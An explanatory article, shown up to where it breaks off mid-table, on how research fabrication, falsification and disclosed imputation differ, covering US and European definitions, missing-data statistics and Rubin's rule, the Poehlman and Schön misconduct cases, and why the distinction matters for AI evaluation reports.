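# Fabricated and imputed data: the research misconduct norm and AI evaluation reports

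## What fabrication, falsification and imputation are

In research, fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification means manipulating research, or changing or omitting data, so that the record does not accurately represent what the researchers did. Research misconduct consists of fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Universities dismiss people for it, and funders bar them from grants. Imputation means replacing a missing value with one inferred from other information by a stated rule or model. Statistical offices, survey firms and medical statisticians do it routinely, and universities teach it.

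Fabrication and imputation both put a number where nobody took a measurement. Readers of reports on artificial intelligence now have a practical reason to tell them apart. AI companies and outside testers publish capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do, usually a set of tasks with a scoring rule), and some of these combine measured values with estimated ones. A measured value is recorded from an observation, while an estimated value is supplied by judgement, a rule or a model where no observation exists. Such an estimate may be ordinary statistics, poor statistics or misconduct, and the definitions that separate these come from laboratory and clinical research.

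### One column, three ways to fill it

Suppose a clinic tests a drug for high blood pressure on eight patients and plans to take one reading from each after six months. Patients 3 and 6 miss their appointments, so two cells in the column of readings are empty.

| Patient | Readings taken | Invention | Undisclosed inference | Disclosed inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
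| 2 | 141 | 141 | 141 | 141 |
| 3 | none | 129 | 138 | 138 (estimated) |
| 4 | 135 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| 5 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 6 | none | 131 | 138 | 138 (estimated) |
| 7 | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| 8 | 142 | 142 | 142 | 142 |
| Mean | 138 | 136 | 138 | 138 |
| Readings claimed in the paper | | 8 | 8 | 6 |

A researcher who invents data fills the two empty cells with 129 and 131 because those numbers look plausible and make the drug look slightly better. A researcher who infers data without disclosing it enters 138, the mean of the six real readings, in both cells and writes that the clinic measured eight patients. In one economics paper, an author filled gaps in the data with Excel's autofill function without disclosing it. A researcher who discloses the inference also enters 138 in both cells, but marks the two values as estimates in the paper, explains how they were calculated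 and reports six readings.

The last two columns of the table contain the same numbers and differ only in what the reader is told about where two of the values came from, so checking the arithmetic cannot distinguish them. Invention differs from both because it follows no rule, so nobody could recompute 129 from the other readings. But someone who sees only the published paper cannot tell invention from undisclosed inference either, and in both cases the paper falsely reports eight readings.

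### The definitions in United States policy

The common federal definition of research misconduct comes from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Federal Policy on Research Misconduct* (2000). It covers fabrication, falsification or plagiarism at any stage from proposing research to reporting it. The policy's definition of fabrication, given at the start of this section, mentions both data and recording because commenters in a public consultation had pointed out that people can make up raw data as well as results. So a researcher who types 129 into the clinic's own spreadsheet may have fabricated data before any paper exists. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the research is "not accurately represented in the research record". That record includes laboratory notes, grant proposals, progress reports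 and talks as well as journal articles.

The policy took effect only as each agency adopted it. The Department of Health and Human Services applies it to biomedical and behavioural research through part 93 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which it revised in September 2024. The department's Office of Research Integrity (2025) oversees the rule, and institutions must follow the revised text for allegations they receive on or after January 1, 2026. The revision and an executive order of May 2025 in the Federal Register (2025) both keep the definition of fabrication word for word, though the order uses the term "scientific misconduct". These rules cover research that is federally funded or proposed for federal funding, which excludes most of what private AI companies publish about their own models.

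A finding of misconduct requires more than conduct that meets the definition. The conduct must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and a preponderance of the evidence must prove the allegation.

Imputation falls outside research misconduct largely because misconduct requires a departure from accepted practice. Neither the 2000 policy nor the revised rule exempts estimated values. A number calculated by a stated rule does not seem to be "made up" in the ordinary sense, but the stronger defense is that statisticians accept imputation and expect authors to report it. The Office of Science and Technology Policy explained that accepted practices may vary between communities and need not be written down, and that it did not mean to ratify them. The revised rule ties these practices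 to funders' requirements and to commonly accepted professional codes or norms.

Undisclosed inference is harder to classify. A rule produced the value 138, so "making up data" fits awkwardly. Falsification fits better, since the researcher has altered a data set of six readings and the record no longer represents what the clinic did. The 2000 policy treats omitted data in a similar way. When commenters objected that researchers sometimes have good reason to leave data out, the office answered that it accepted established practice but that omission becomes falsification when it misleads the reader about the results. It would be odd to apply a different test to values that a researcher adds. The National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026), the main US funder of biomedical research, left the label open in a similar situation. It warned researchers that generating data with AI and claiming to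 have obtained them another way "could constitute fabrication or falsification". Under either label, the false statement of origin makes the act possible misconduct.

### State of mind, honest error and proof

The 2005 version of part 93 used "intentionally", "knowingly" and "recklessly" without defining them. Under the revised rule, a person acts intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, and knowingly if they are aware of the act. A person acts recklessly if they propose, perform, review or report research with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. On a plain reading, awareness of the act is an easy standard to meet. Someone who types 138 into two empty cells and then writes "eight readings" is aware of doing both, even if they think the matter trivial.

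Investigators can rarely observe a state of mind, so they infer it. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) lists emails, file metadata, successive drafts and interviews as sources of evidence. Signs of intentional and knowing conduct include falsifications that all support one hypothesis, a motive such as pressure from a referee's comments, and a number or pattern of falsifications that could not have arisen otherwise. An institution may find that a person acted both intentionally and knowingly, but a finding of recklessness excludes the other two.

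A person is reckless only if they knew of the risk. Showing that they departed from accepted practice or should have taken more care is not enough by itself. The head of the clinic's research group is careless to sign the paper without opening the spreadsheet. The case for recklessness would be much stronger if a nurse had already told the head of the group that the file contained readings for patients who never came.

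The definition of research misconduct excludes honest error and difference of opinion. The Office of Science and Technology Policy included this exclusion without obliging institutions to disprove every possible mistake. During the 2024 revision, the Office of Research Integrity proposed formal definitions of both terms, then dropped them after commenters called them unnecessary or unhelpful. Its *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) advises committees to consider whether the problem occurred once or belongs to a pattern, whether such a mistake is scientifically plausible, and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct it. Where there are many allegations, the committee can also check whether most of the errors moved the data towards the hypothesis.

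In the clinic, a spreadsheet formula might copy the column mean into blank cells without anyone noticing. One such slip, corrected when the researcher discovers it, looks like honest error, but twenty filled blanks across four papers, nearly all favouring the drug, do not. The exception for difference of opinion covers a disagreement between two statisticians about whether 138 is a sensible estimate for patient 3, but not a false statement that patient 3 came to the clinic.

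Misconduct must be proven by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the allegation is more likely true than not. This is a lower standard than in criminal law. Some commenters on the 2000 policy wanted "clear and convincing" evidence because of what an accused researcher stands to lose. The Office of Science and Technology Policy replied that the public stands to lose more, and that most civil fraud cases already use the lower standard. The institution bears the burden of proof, but if a researcher claims to hold the original records and refuses to produce them, the refusal counts as evidence against them. This provision matters for invented data, such as the data for patients 3 and 6, because no original records can exist.

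### The European wording

European academies use almost the same categories, with two differences in wording. *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), from ALLEA, the European federation of academies, defines fabrication as inventing data or results and recording them "as if they were real". The American definition has no such phrase. Read literally, it would cover a simulated data set that a paper openly labels as simulated, which is excluded only because misconduct must also depart from accepted practice. The second difference is that the European definition of falsification covers changing, omitting or suppressing data "without justification". The code also lists lesser violations, such as misusing statistics and withholding data without good reason. Its principles extend to privately funded research, but it is a framework for self-regulation and has no legal force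 of its own.

### Why values go missing

Whether an estimate for patient 3 is any good depends on why the patient stayed away. Statisticians classify missing data by the process that produced the gaps, a system that dates to a 1976 paper by the American statistician Donald Rubin. If R is the pattern of gaps, Y_obs the observed values and Y_mis the unobserved values, the classes differ in what the probability of R depends on.

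Data are missing completely at random when the probability that a value is missing depends on neither the observed values, Y_obs, nor the missing ones, Y_mis. For example, the battery in a clinic's blood pressure monitor might fail one Tuesday, so that the clinic has no readings for that day's patients. The remaining patients are then a random subset of the whole group, and their mean is a fair estimate of the group's mean, only less precise.

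Data are missing at random when the probability of a gap may depend on Y_obs but, once that is taken into account, not on Y_mis. Despite the name, the gaps can be far from random in the everyday sense. For example, a larger trial might have 50 younger and 50 older patients, with true mean blood pressures of 130 and 150, so the true mean for the whole group is 140. All the younger patients attend, but only 30 of the older ones do, because travel is harder for them. Among the older patients, attendance is unrelated to blood pressure. The mean of the 80 readings is (50 × 130 + 30 × 150) / 80 = 137.5, which is too low. Filling the 20 gaps with 137.5 leaves the mean at 137.5. Because ages were recorded, the gaps can instead be filled with 150, the mean of the older patients who attended, which gives the correct mean of 140.

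Data are missing not at random when absence depends on the unseen value itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. Suppose that the 20 absent patients stayed at home because their blood pressure was making them ill, and that they would have averaged 165. The 30 older patients who came averaged 140, so the true mean of the older group is still 150 and the true mean of everyone is still 140. An analyst who fills the gaps by age enters 140 for each absent patient and gets an overall mean of 135, which is five points too low, although the same procedure worked before. The analyst could not detect the error from the 80 readings, because they are also compatible with absent patients who average 140.

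The observed data alone therefore cannot show whether values are missing at random. Analysts can run a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under other assumptions to see how far the result moves. In this example, they might add a fixed amount to each of the 20 filled values. Every 5 points added raises the overall mean by 1, so adding 10 gives 137 and adding 25 gives the true 140. A reader who knows something about absent patients can then judge whether the conclusion would hold under a plausible addition, although the analysis does not identify the right one.

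### Single and multiple imputation

Single imputation fills each gap with one value, such as the mean of the column, the mean of a similar group, the prediction of a regression (a fitted formula that relates the missing quantity to recorded ones), or an answer copied from a similar respondent. Some of these methods estimate the average much better than others, but they all share a weakness when the analyst then treats the filled-in values as observations.

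The weakness shows up in the standard error of the mean, which measures how much a sample mean would typically vary if one repeated the study with new people. It equals the standard deviation, the spread of the individual values, divided by the square root of the number of values. Say that a study plans 100 values and obtains 80, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the gaps are missing completely at random. The correct standard error is

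10 / √80 = 1.12.

Now fill the 20 gaps with the mean of the 80 values. The mean stays the same. The standard deviation falls to about 8.93, because a fifth of the cells now sit exactly at the centre and add nothing to the spread. The count rises to 100. The apparent standard error is

8.93 / √100 = 0.89,

which is about 20% too small. Both changes push in the same direction. A standard error of 0.89 is what one would expect from about 125 genuine readings, so a study with 80 observations passes for one larger than its authors ever planned. In general the understatement is close to the share of the column that is missing: with half the values missing, the apparent standard error is half the correct one.

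Filling each gap with a random value instead of the mean solves only part of the problem. If the values come from a distribution with the same mean and spread, the standard deviation stays near 10. But the apparent standard error is 1.00, because the analyst still counts the 20 random values as observed patients, for a total of 100.

Multiple imputation, which Rubin developed for surveys, deals with this by filling each gap several times. The analyst fits a model to the observed values, then draws a plausible mean and spread from the range that the data allow, since 80 readings do not pin these down exactly. From that mean and spread the analyst draws a value for every gap. Repeating the whole procedure m times yields m completed data sets, identical in the observed cells and different in the filled ones. The analyst runs the same calculation on each and averages the m answers to get the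 final estimate. Rubin's rule gives the uncertainty of that average:

T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

Here T is the total variance of the final estimate, and its square root is the standard error to report. W is the within-imputation variance, the average over the m completed data sets of the squared standard error each would give if all its values were real. B is the between-imputation variance, which measures how much the estimates from the m data sets differ. It is the sum of their squared distances from their average, divided by m − 1. The term 1/m adds a small allowance for using a limited number of data sets.

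In the example, each completed data set has 100 values with a standard deviation of about 10, so W is about 10²/100 = 1.00. The average of the 20 filled values varies from one data set to the next with a variance of 10²/20 + 10²/80 = 6.25, where the second part reflects doubt about the true mean. Those 20 cells are a fifth of the column, so the column's mean varies by (1/5)² × 6.25, which makes B about 0.25. With m = 20,

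T = 1.00 + 1.05 × 0.25 = 1.26,

and the standard error is √1.26 = 1.12. This is the figure that the 80 real readings gave by themselves. The agreement is reassuring, and it also shows that imputation creates no information. When the analyst knows nothing about the absent patients, the best that an honest imputation can do is return to the answer from the people who came. It becomes worth the trouble when other columns, such as age in the larger trial, carry information about the missing values. Even then the result depends on the model being roughly right, and standard versions assume that the data are missing at random. Rubin's rule has no term for a wrong assumption.

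### Reasons for the norm

Science relies largely on measurements that readers did not witness. A referee who receives a clinic's readings can check the sums and question the design, but must trust the authors that the nurse took them. An estimate is different, because a reader who knows the rule that produced it can recompute it, criticise it or reject it. Passing an estimate off as a measurement makes readers take on trust a value they could otherwise have examined.

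The standard error of 0.89 from the arithmetic above makes the mean look more precise than it is. With the correct standard error of 1.12, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 points either side of the mean, but with 0.89 it extends only about 1.75. Intervals built that way would contain the true value about 88% of the time, so a test that should give a false positive in 5% of cases would give one in about 12%. Invented values can distort the result more, since the person who invents them controls the mean as well as the spread.

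Other people then build on the result. A laboratory that tries to extend a fabricated finding may spend years and a grant on the attempt, and its failure will at first look like incompetence. ALLEA lists wasted resources among the harms of misconduct, and the American rule includes conserving public funds among its purposes. In medicine, patients may take a drug that does not work or a dose based on invented readings. Part 93 normally applies only to misconduct within six years of an allegation, but the limit does not apply if the misconduct might have a substantial adverse effect on public health or safety.

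Leaving fabrication unpunished is also unfair to researchers who collect real data, because they do work that their rivals skip. Another clinic might have telephoned its absent patients for a month, sent a nurse to their homes, and ended with 94 readings out of 100 and an untidy result. Its researchers compete for the same journals and posts as the colleague who made up the missing readings in a minute.

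### True conclusions and disclosed estimates

People accused of inventing data sometimes answer that the conclusion was right anyway. It may well have been. Suppose that the drug really does lower blood pressure, as the researcher believed when typing 129 and 131. The trouble is that the researcher would have typed the same numbers if the drug did nothing. Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, which Bayes' theorem expresses as

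odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H),

where H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence and P(E | H) is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. For values that someone would have written down regardless, the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds should not move. A reader who takes the values for measurements will move them all the same. If the conclusion is true, the reader has come to believe it more firmly for a reason that does not exist.

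Invented data can do harm even when the researcher's belief is correct. Readers rarely take only a yes or a no from a paper. They also use the size of the effect, the spread and the number of patients in dose calculations and in meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. All of those figures can be wrong when the direction of the effect is right. A researcher with good grounds for confidence can publish those grounds instead. Researchers who turn out to be mistaken were often just as sure beforehand, so a rule that let confident researchers invent data would protect nobody. The legal definitions accordingly make no exception for correct results, and concern how the numbers arose and how the record represents them.

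An imputed 138 also gives no information about patient 3. The objection doesn't apply to it because the paper labels it as imputed and a sound analysis doesn't count it as an observation. Rubin's rule met the second condition by bringing the standard error back to 1.12. Disclosure is necessary because without it a reader cannot remove the imputed values, fill them by a different rule or correct the standard error.

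An author can disclose everything and still be wrong. In the larger trial, an author who writes that "we replaced 20 missing readings with the mean of the others" has been open about the method but still reports 137.5 where the truth is 140. The disclosure doesn't correct the standard error of 0.89 either. A line in an appendix saying that some values were imputed tells the reader very little. To redo the work, a reader needs to know how many values were imputed, which ones, by what rule, and the likely reason they were missing. It also helps a great deal to see the result without the imputed values. Under the American rule, openly using a poor method will usually be honest error or a difference of opinion, and so not misconduct. The European code comes closer to treating it as misconduct, because it lists the misuse of statistics as an unacceptable practice and gives the example of inappropriately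 suggesting that a result is statistically significant.

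## Eric Poehlman's altered and invented patient measurements

Eric Poehlman was a professor of medicine at the University of Vermont who studied obesity, ageing and the body's use of energy, and published more than 200 papers. In 2005 he admitted that he had altered and invented measurements in papers and grant applications over about ten years. A federal judge sent him to prison the following year. Unlike the researcher in the blood pressure example, who only had to fill two empty cells, Poehlman also overwrote readings that his laboratory had taken, and he published a six-year study of 35 women that he never carried out.

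### The study of ageing

Between 1987 and 1993 the University of Vermont ran physical tests on volunteers, and in 1996 Poehlman began recruiting the same people for a second round. This longitudinal study compared each person with their own earlier results, so differences between generations could not be mistaken for effects of age. The tests covered resting metabolic rate (the energy a body uses at rest), fat and muscle, fitness, cholesterol, insulin and glucose. Some volunteers also drank water enriched in heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. A laboratory can calculate a person's energy use in daily life from the rates at which these two forms leave the body.

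According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Findings of Scientific Misconduct*, Poehlman gave false numbers of volunteers and false averages in two grant applications, in May 1999 and February 2000. He claimed 130 people at the first visit and 70 at the second. In July 2000 he sent a colleague a spreadsheet with 135 values of daily energy use for each visit, nearly double the number of second visits he had claimed five months earlier. He had made up many of the values and swapped the first and second visits' readings in most of the others.

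In an invented example of such an exchange, six volunteers have their daily energy use measured twice, in kilocalories, and someone then swaps the first and second readings for volunteers A, C and E.

| Volunteer | First visit, measured | Second visit, measured | First visit, altered | Second visit, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2300 | 2450 | 2450 | 2300 |
| B | 2600 | 2500 | 2600 | 2500 |
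| C | 2200 | 2250 | 2250 | 2200 |
| D | 2500 | 2350 | 2500 | 2350 |
| E | 2400 | 2500 | 2500 | 2400 |
| F | 2700 | 2650 | 2700 | 2650 |
| Mean | 2450 | 2450 | 2500 | 2400 |

In the real readings, three people's values rise, three people's fall, and the average stays the same. After the swap, all six fall, by an average of 100 kilocalories. The standard error of that average change is about 18 kilocalories, and a standard test would give a probability of about 0.003 for a change this large arising by chance. Every number in the altered columns is still a genuine measurement of the right person, but some are assigned to the wrong visit. A referee who looked for impossible values or suspiciously round figures would therefore find nothing. Someone has to compare the file with the original records or an earlier version to detect the swap.

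Several versions of Poehlman's data file survived. The Office of Research Integrity found that the changes began immediately after he put a young technician in charge of the data and arranged access for himself. By early summer 2000 he had altered or invented values for body fat, leisure activity and maximum oxygen uptake. He did the same with cholesterol, insulin, resting metabolic rate and glucose in August, and with body composition measured by X-ray scan in the autumn. He gave versions of the file to at least six co-workers, some of whom were going to write papers from it. A 2001 review article that he wrote with one of them reported that resting metabolic rate declined with age. The results closely resembled false ones that Poehlman had presented at a conference. He later admitted that he had acted alone, so the co-workers evidently used the data in good faith and had no reason to doubt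 it.

Poehlman replaced real readings and gave the altered file to colleagues as data. His changes produced the trends with age that he described in his grant applications. These changes have little in common with imputation, in which an analyst fills in only missing values.

On about August 17, the false cholesterol, insulin, metabolic and glucose values belonged to volunteers whose names fell in the second half of the alphabet. By about August 22, Poehlman had changed the remaining glucose values as well. This pattern is hard to reconcile with any statistical rule, because a person's place in the alphabet is unrelated to their glucose. It looks more as if he was working through a list and was halfway done on the first date.

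### Visits that never took place

In November 1995 Poehlman and two co-authors published a paper on menopause in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. It reported that they had tested 35 healthy women twice, six years apart, and that 18 had gone through menopause by the second test. At most three of the women had come back for a second visit. The reported number of women at the first visit was also false, and Poehlman eventually admitted that he had never conducted the study.

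The invented study was valuable to Poehlman because a real one takes years. He cited it to funders as proof that he could run a longitudinal project, and its results supported the hypotheses he wanted money to test. The U.S. Department of Justice (2005) counted nine applications to the NIH, two to the Department of Agriculture and six further papers that used the false data. He did not always describe the study consistently. One application gave the follow-up as seven years, and in a conference talk in October 2000 he reported 40 women instead of 35.

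Other scientists also relied on the paper. Payne reported in *The aftermath of fraud* that they had cited it more than 150 times. One researcher told Payne that they would have to re-evaluate their own findings because of the false statements in Poehlman's work.

Poehlman also falsely claimed to have taken muscle samples from five people in 1994 and again in 1999. In grant applications in 1999 and 2000, he reported invented preliminary results from a real trial of hormone replacement therapy on which he was a co-investigator. He had no access to the trial's data. The trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the researchers nor the patients knew who was receiving the hormones, and the results stayed sealed until 2002.

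Poehlman presented figures for an unfinished trial as findings, in the part of a grant application where reviewers look for evidence that the project will work. Grant applications can legitimately include forecasts of an unfinished trial, and researchers routinely use the effect they expect to calculate how many patients they need. If Poehlman had presented the figures as his expectations, reviewers could have asked what he based them on.

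### Larger groups with the same averages

Poehlman falsified some of the data just by increasing the number of people. In one application for a study of Alzheimer's disease, he reported on 7 patients and 13 healthy people for comparison. In a later one he reported on 14 and 26, twice as many, but many of the averages and standard deviations stayed the same. In the earlier application he had claimed no significant differences between the groups, but in the later one he claimed that the patients had significantly less lean tissue and more fat.

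The arithmetic of standard errors explains why doubling the groups helps. When two groups have the same standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference between their means is

s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. With 7 and 13 people this comes to 0.47s, and with 14 and 26 to 0.33s. Suppose that the patients and the healthy people differ by 0.75 standard deviations. In the smaller groups that is 1.6 standard errors, which falls short of the usual threshold of about two. In the doubled groups the same difference is 2.3 standard errors and counts as significant. This is the fault of the undisclosed mean imputation described earlier, where 20 filled cells passed for 20 patients, taken much further.

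Poehlman repeatedly overstated the number of people in his studies. In April 1999 he compared 13 women on hormone therapy with 13 who were not. In January 2000 he reported groups of 25 and 23, but seven of the eight averages and standard deviations for abdominal fat and physical activity had not changed. A pilot study of weight loss began with groups of 3 and 4 people, but he reported 8 and 7 in one application and 10 and 10 in another. In a genetic study he claimed 40 people in each group when the true number was between 8 and 13, depending on the group and the measurement.

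Unlike the swapped readings, these falsifications left signs a reader could find without the laboratory's records. Adding patients almost always changes an average or a standard deviation slightly, so a table in which the groups double in size and the other figures stay the same is a warning sign. But a reviewer would have had to compare both applications, and reviewers normally judge only the one they are given.

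Poehlman also falsified results meant to check his earlier work. In 1991 he had reported that endurance training raised levels of norepinephrine, a stress hormone, in older people. He and his colleagues designed two more studies, published in 1992 and 1994, to reproduce the result under better controls. Because he falsified the norepinephrine data in both, the Office of Research Integrity concluded that nobody could rely on the original report either.

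### DeNino's complaint and the federal misconduct system

Walter DeNino, a research assistant in Poehlman's laboratory, became convinced in the autumn of 2000 that Poehlman had altered the ageing data. DeNino complained to the university, which investigated from December 2000 to April 2002.

The university had to have a procedure for such complaints because of scandals in the 1980s. In 1981 colleagues at Harvard caught John Darsee, a young cardiologist, forging laboratory data. Congress began holding hearings on scientific fraud that year, and in 1985 it passed a law requiring institutions that sought federal health research money to have a process for reviewing allegations. Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who had reported invented results on drug treatment for people with intellectual disabilities, pleaded guilty in 1988 to making false statements in grant applications. The Public Health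 Service issued its first misconduct regulation in 1989 and set up two offices to handle cases, which it merged in 1992 to form the Office of Research Integrity. Congress made the office independent of the NIH in 1993.

Poehlman fought the investigation, suing the university in April 2001 and asking a federal court for a temporary restraining order. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he destroyed electronic evidence, gave false testimony and influenced other witnesses to supply false documents. He told the investigation committee that he had never used the ageing data in grant applications or public talks. He also wrote that the women in the menopause study had not stayed overnight at the university's research centre for their second visit, which might have explained a lack of inpatient records, but none of the women had made a second visit there.

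One of his false statements was about a slide he had shown at the conference in October 2000, which covered the loss of abdominal fat in women who were or were not taking hormones. He told the committee that the slide had been labeled "hypothesized", and submitted a copy with that label. The Office of Research Integrity found that he had added the word afterwards to mislead the committee.

If the conference audience had seen the results labelled as hypothetical, Poehlman would not have been claiming that anyone had measured them. Adding the label later did not change what he had told the audience. It also weakened any defence of honest error, because it suggested that he understood what the original slide lacked.

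Poehlman resigned in September 2001 and moved to a research post in Montreal. In October 2003 the *Annals of Internal Medicine* retracted the menopause paper based on the university's findings. Poehlman asked the editor to withdraw the retraction and threatened to sue for libel. By then the university had referred the case to federal investigators, who reviewed all his grant applications and publications.

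### The settlement and the prison sentence

The case ended in a combined criminal, civil and administrative settlement, announced on March 17, 2005. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Poehlman submitted 17 grant applications with false data between about 1992 and 2000. He requested about $11.6 million in these applications, and the NIH and the Department of Agriculture spent about $2.9 million as a result. He agreed to plead guilty to making false statements in one application, from April 1999, for which the NIH had paid $542,000. He also agreed to pay $180,000 to settle a civil complaint and $16,000 towards DeNino's legal fees. DeNino had sued under the False Claims Act, which allows a private person to sue on the government's behalf over money obtained by fraud.

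Under the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Voluntary Exclusion and Settlement Agreement*, Poehlman accepted the findings of misconduct and agreed to be excluded for life from federal research funding and from advising the Public Health Service. He also had to ask for ten papers to be retracted or corrected, in letters that the Office of Research Integrity wrote and he signed without changes.

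Even so, some journals were slow to act. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows retractions, reported that one journal withdrew its paper 12 years after the finding.

When Poehlman agreed to plead guilty, The Scientist's *Researcher admits faking data* raised the possibility that he would serve little or no time in prison. In June 2006 the judge sentenced him to a year and a day, citing the need to deter other scientists. He was the first American academic to go to prison for falsifying data in a grant application. Breuning's earlier sentence included 60 days in a halfway house.

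Punishment as severe as Poehlman's is unusual. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Newsletter* (2005) recorded findings of misconduct against eight people in 2004, six of whom lost access to federal funds for three years. The Scientist reported that the office had announced just two cases in 2025. In a commentary on Poehlman's punishment, Tilden writes that administrative remedies such as exclusion from funding mainly protect research programmes, while fines and criminal penalties deter and punish.

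Poehlman was criminally charged with making false statements to the government to get money. The law he broke covers false statements in matters within federal jurisdiction and carries a maximum sentence of five years. It would not normally apply to a scientist who invented data for a journal without involving a federal agency. Most later prosecutions have also relied on false statements to the government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former MIT Professor Pleads Guilty to False Statements* (2011) reports that Luk Van Parijs, a former Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor, pleaded guilty to making one false statement in a grant application. Dong-Pyou Han of Iowa State University was sentenced to 57 months in prison in 2015. He had falsified data to make an experimental HIV vaccine appear to work in rabbits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Iowa State Researcher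 Pleads Guilty to Making False Statements* (2015). He added human blood components to the rabbits' blood, so the laboratory's instruments gave accurate readings of doctored samples.

Prosecutors have sometimes used fraud charges instead. Physics World's *Former Lawrence Livermore physicist begins jail term* (2017) reports that Sean Darin Kinion received 18 months for mail fraud after sending false data and reports to the government agency funding his research. Scott Reuben, an anaesthesiologist in Massachusetts, falsified studies that favoured the painkiller Celebrex. He pleaded guilty to health care fraud in 2010 and was sentenced to six months in prison and $360,000 in restitution.

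## Jan Hendrik Schön's calculated curves published as measurements

Jan Hendrik Schön was a German physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey. Between 1998 and 2001 he published a series of spectacular results on electronic devices made from carbon-based materials. In 2002 an outside committee found that he had committed misconduct. He had presented the same curves as the results of different experiments, and in some graphs he had plotted the output of a model, calculated from an equation, as if it were measured data.

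### Transistors and superconductors made from organic crystals

Organic materials are made of carbon-based molecules, and most of them conduct electricity badly. Physicists compare conductors by their mobility, which is how fast charges drift in an electric field of a given strength. Natelson (2018), who was a young researcher at Bell Labs in the late 1990s, recalls in *Looking back on the Schön affair* that organic materials then typically had a mobility of about 0.01 in the usual units, compared with 1,000 for a silicon crystal. Christian Kloc, a chemist at Bell Labs, grew unusually pure organic crystals and gave them to Schön, who reported building working devices from them.

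Most of these devices were field-effect transistors. To make one, the experimenter coats a crystal with a thin insulating layer, usually aluminium oxide, and puts an electrode called the gate on top. A voltage on the gate draws charges to the crystal's surface or drives them away, which controls how much current can flow along the surface between two other electrodes. The transistor therefore works as a switch. It also lets a physicist change the number of mobile charges in a material by adjusting the voltage instead of adding impurities.

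Schön and his colleagues reported that with enough charge at the surface, several organic crystals became superconductors, which have no electrical resistance below a certain temperature. They claimed the same for polythiophene, a plastic, and for crystals of carbon-60, a ball-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms. They also reported an organic laser and, in late 2001, transistors in which current flowed through a layer one molecule thick, and even through single molecules.

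Superconductivity required very strong electric fields, perhaps 80 million volts per centimetre, which would destroy most insulating layers. Schön made his layers on a machine at the University of Konstanz in Germany, where he had earned his doctorate. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tried to copy the technique reached about 15 million volts per centimetre. According to Physics World, people took the difficulty of reproducing the work as a sign of how good the Bell Labs crystals and experimenters were.

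### Identical noise in different experiments

Every electrical measurement contains noise, meaning small random fluctuations from the device, the instruments and their surroundings. If a physicist measures the same transistor twice, the two curves should have the same overall shape but different fluctuations.

Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that some Bell Labs researchers told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton University, that two of Schön's papers contained very similar graphs. The papers, in *Nature* and *Science*, described transistors made from different molecular layers. When the curves were overlaid, the noise at both ends matched wiggle for wiggle. Schön said he had mixed up the figures, and he published a correction.

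Paul McEuen of Cornell University then found the same noise at the high-voltage end of a third curve, in an earlier paper about a transistor made from crystals of pentacene, another organic material. Sohn and McEuen later found two more sets of matching curves. The suspicions now covered six papers, and Schön was the only author on all of them.

It is practically impossible for independent measurements to have identical noise by chance. Suppose the noise at each point can take ten distinguishable values, all equally likely, and each curve has 20 points. The chance that two independent measurements match at every point is 1 in 10²⁰. Sending a journal the wrong file could explain one duplicate, but it is a poor explanation when the same noise appears in a third paper about another material.

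Bell Labs managers had known of some problems with Schön's work since autumn 2001 but had attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. In late May 2002 they appointed a committee of five physicists and engineers, chaired by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. The committee used the federal misconduct policy as a guide, although the policy was binding only on federally funded research.

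### Substituted data

*Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) presents the committee's findings. By June 20 the committee had received allegations about 25 papers with 20 co-authors. It chose 24 of these allegations to examine in detail and sorted them into cases of substituted data, unrealistic precision, and results that contradict known physics.

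Substitution meant using a whole figure, a single curve or part of a curve to represent a different material, device or condition. A graph in the polythiophene paper is a clear example. It showed how the plastic's resistance changed with temperature at four densities of surface charge. The plastic supposedly became a superconductor at the highest density, 2.6 × 10¹⁴ charges per square centimetre, but not at the next highest, 4.9 × 10¹³. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that the committee took the numbers behind the graph from an early draft and divided the curve for the second-highest density by 3.96. The result matched the curve for the highest density at every point except one, which lay below the temperature where superconductivity supposedly began.

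The noise shrank by the same factor as the resistance, which is suspicious. A fourfold drop in resistance alone would not be, because more charge at the surface should lower it. If three readings in one run are 792, 796 and 788 ohms, dividing by 3.96 gives about 200, 201 and 199. A separate run at a higher charge density might well average 200 ohms, but its random errors would not be expected to equal the first run's errors divided by 3.96.

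Schön accepted that the polythiophene data were invalid and could not explain how they arose. The committee called this a clear and unambiguous case of misconduct.

### Unrealistic precision

Some of Schön's data were more regular than a real experiment could produce. MRS Bulletin's *Independent Committee Finds Scientific Misconduct in Investigation of Bell Labs Researcher* (2002) gives the example of a 2000 *Nature* paper on carbon-60, which showed about 20 curves of resistance against temperature, one for each gate voltage. The committee calculated the slope of the plotted data at each temperature and found that the slopes fell on a strikingly straight line.

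The following invented example shows why a straight line is suspicious. The calculated column follows R = 20 + 0.002T², where R is resistance in ohms and T is temperature in kelvins. The recorded column is what an instrument might read if this equation were true and the noise were a few tenths of an ohm.

| Temperature (K) | Calculated resistance | Change from previous row | Recorded resistance | Change from previous row |
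|---|---|---|---|---|
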